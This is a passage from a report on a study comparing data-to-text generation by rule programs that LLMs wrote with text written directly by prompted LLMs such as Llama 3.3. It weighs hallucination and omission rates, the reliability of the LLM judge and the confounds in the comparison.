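| Rules written by Qwen 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Rules written by Llama 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Llama did slightly better than the rules written by GPT-4.1 on true and fictional facts. When names were switched, Llama produced three times as many texts with additions as the rules did. A rule prints whatever name it is given, while a language model can correct a false statement or comment on it, as Llama 4 Scout did with the album from 1848.

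Llama 3.3 was judging its own texts here, which might favour them. But it had also been the evaluator while the agents wrote the rules, so every program had already been revised repeatedly to satisfy it. Both competitors therefore had an advantage, and it is hard to say whose was larger. The judge's prompt for finding additions was also muddled, because it covered only errors "relating to the fluency of the text", apparently a leftover from another prompt.

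The experts' results partly check the judge's. On WebNLG, the judge flagged additions in 4.4 per cent of Llama's texts, and the experts found major hallucinations in 5 per cent. For GPT-4.1's rules the figures were 2.9 and 0 per cent. At a true rate of 2.9 per cent, a sample of 100 texts would contain no additions only about one time in 20, so the judge probably raised some false alarms. The judge's omission rate for BART was 53 per cent, more than twice the experts' figure. The judge therefore seems accurate enough to separate BART from the other systems, but not to rank systems one or two points apart.

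Nobody checked the switched-name results by hand. A judge biased against false statements could have inflated Llama's 20.9 per cent, but the same bias should have affected the rate for the rules, which rose by only 3.5 points from true facts to switched names. Most of the gap is therefore probably real for Llama 3.3. It may not apply to newer models, because false inputs made little difference in the tests by Kochelka and colleagues.

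The judge also found more omissions in the texts from GPT-4.1's rules than in Llama's on all four test sets, for example 11.1 per cent compared with 8.0 per cent on WebNLG. On a fifth set, OpenDialKG, which contains facts from conversations, the rules did better, with additions in 1.3 per cent of texts and omissions in 2.2 per cent, compared with 3.0 and 6.3 per cent for Llama.

GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than Llama, and Lango and Dušek did not prompt it to write the texts itself, so comparing its rules with prompted Llama does not separate the effect of using rules from that of using a better model. The closest they come to a controlled test is using Llama 3.3 both to write the texts directly and to write the rules. Llama's rules produced far fewer additions than direct prompting on the set with switched names, but somewhat more on the other three GEM and WebNLG sets and on OpenDialKG (5.6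 against 3.0 per cent). They also omitted more facts on every set. With the same model in both roles, rules protected against corrections of the input but did not otherwise reduce additions. Rules by Qwen 2.5, an older open model of similar size, produced fewer additions than Llama's on all five sets, so the result depends heavily on how well the model can program.
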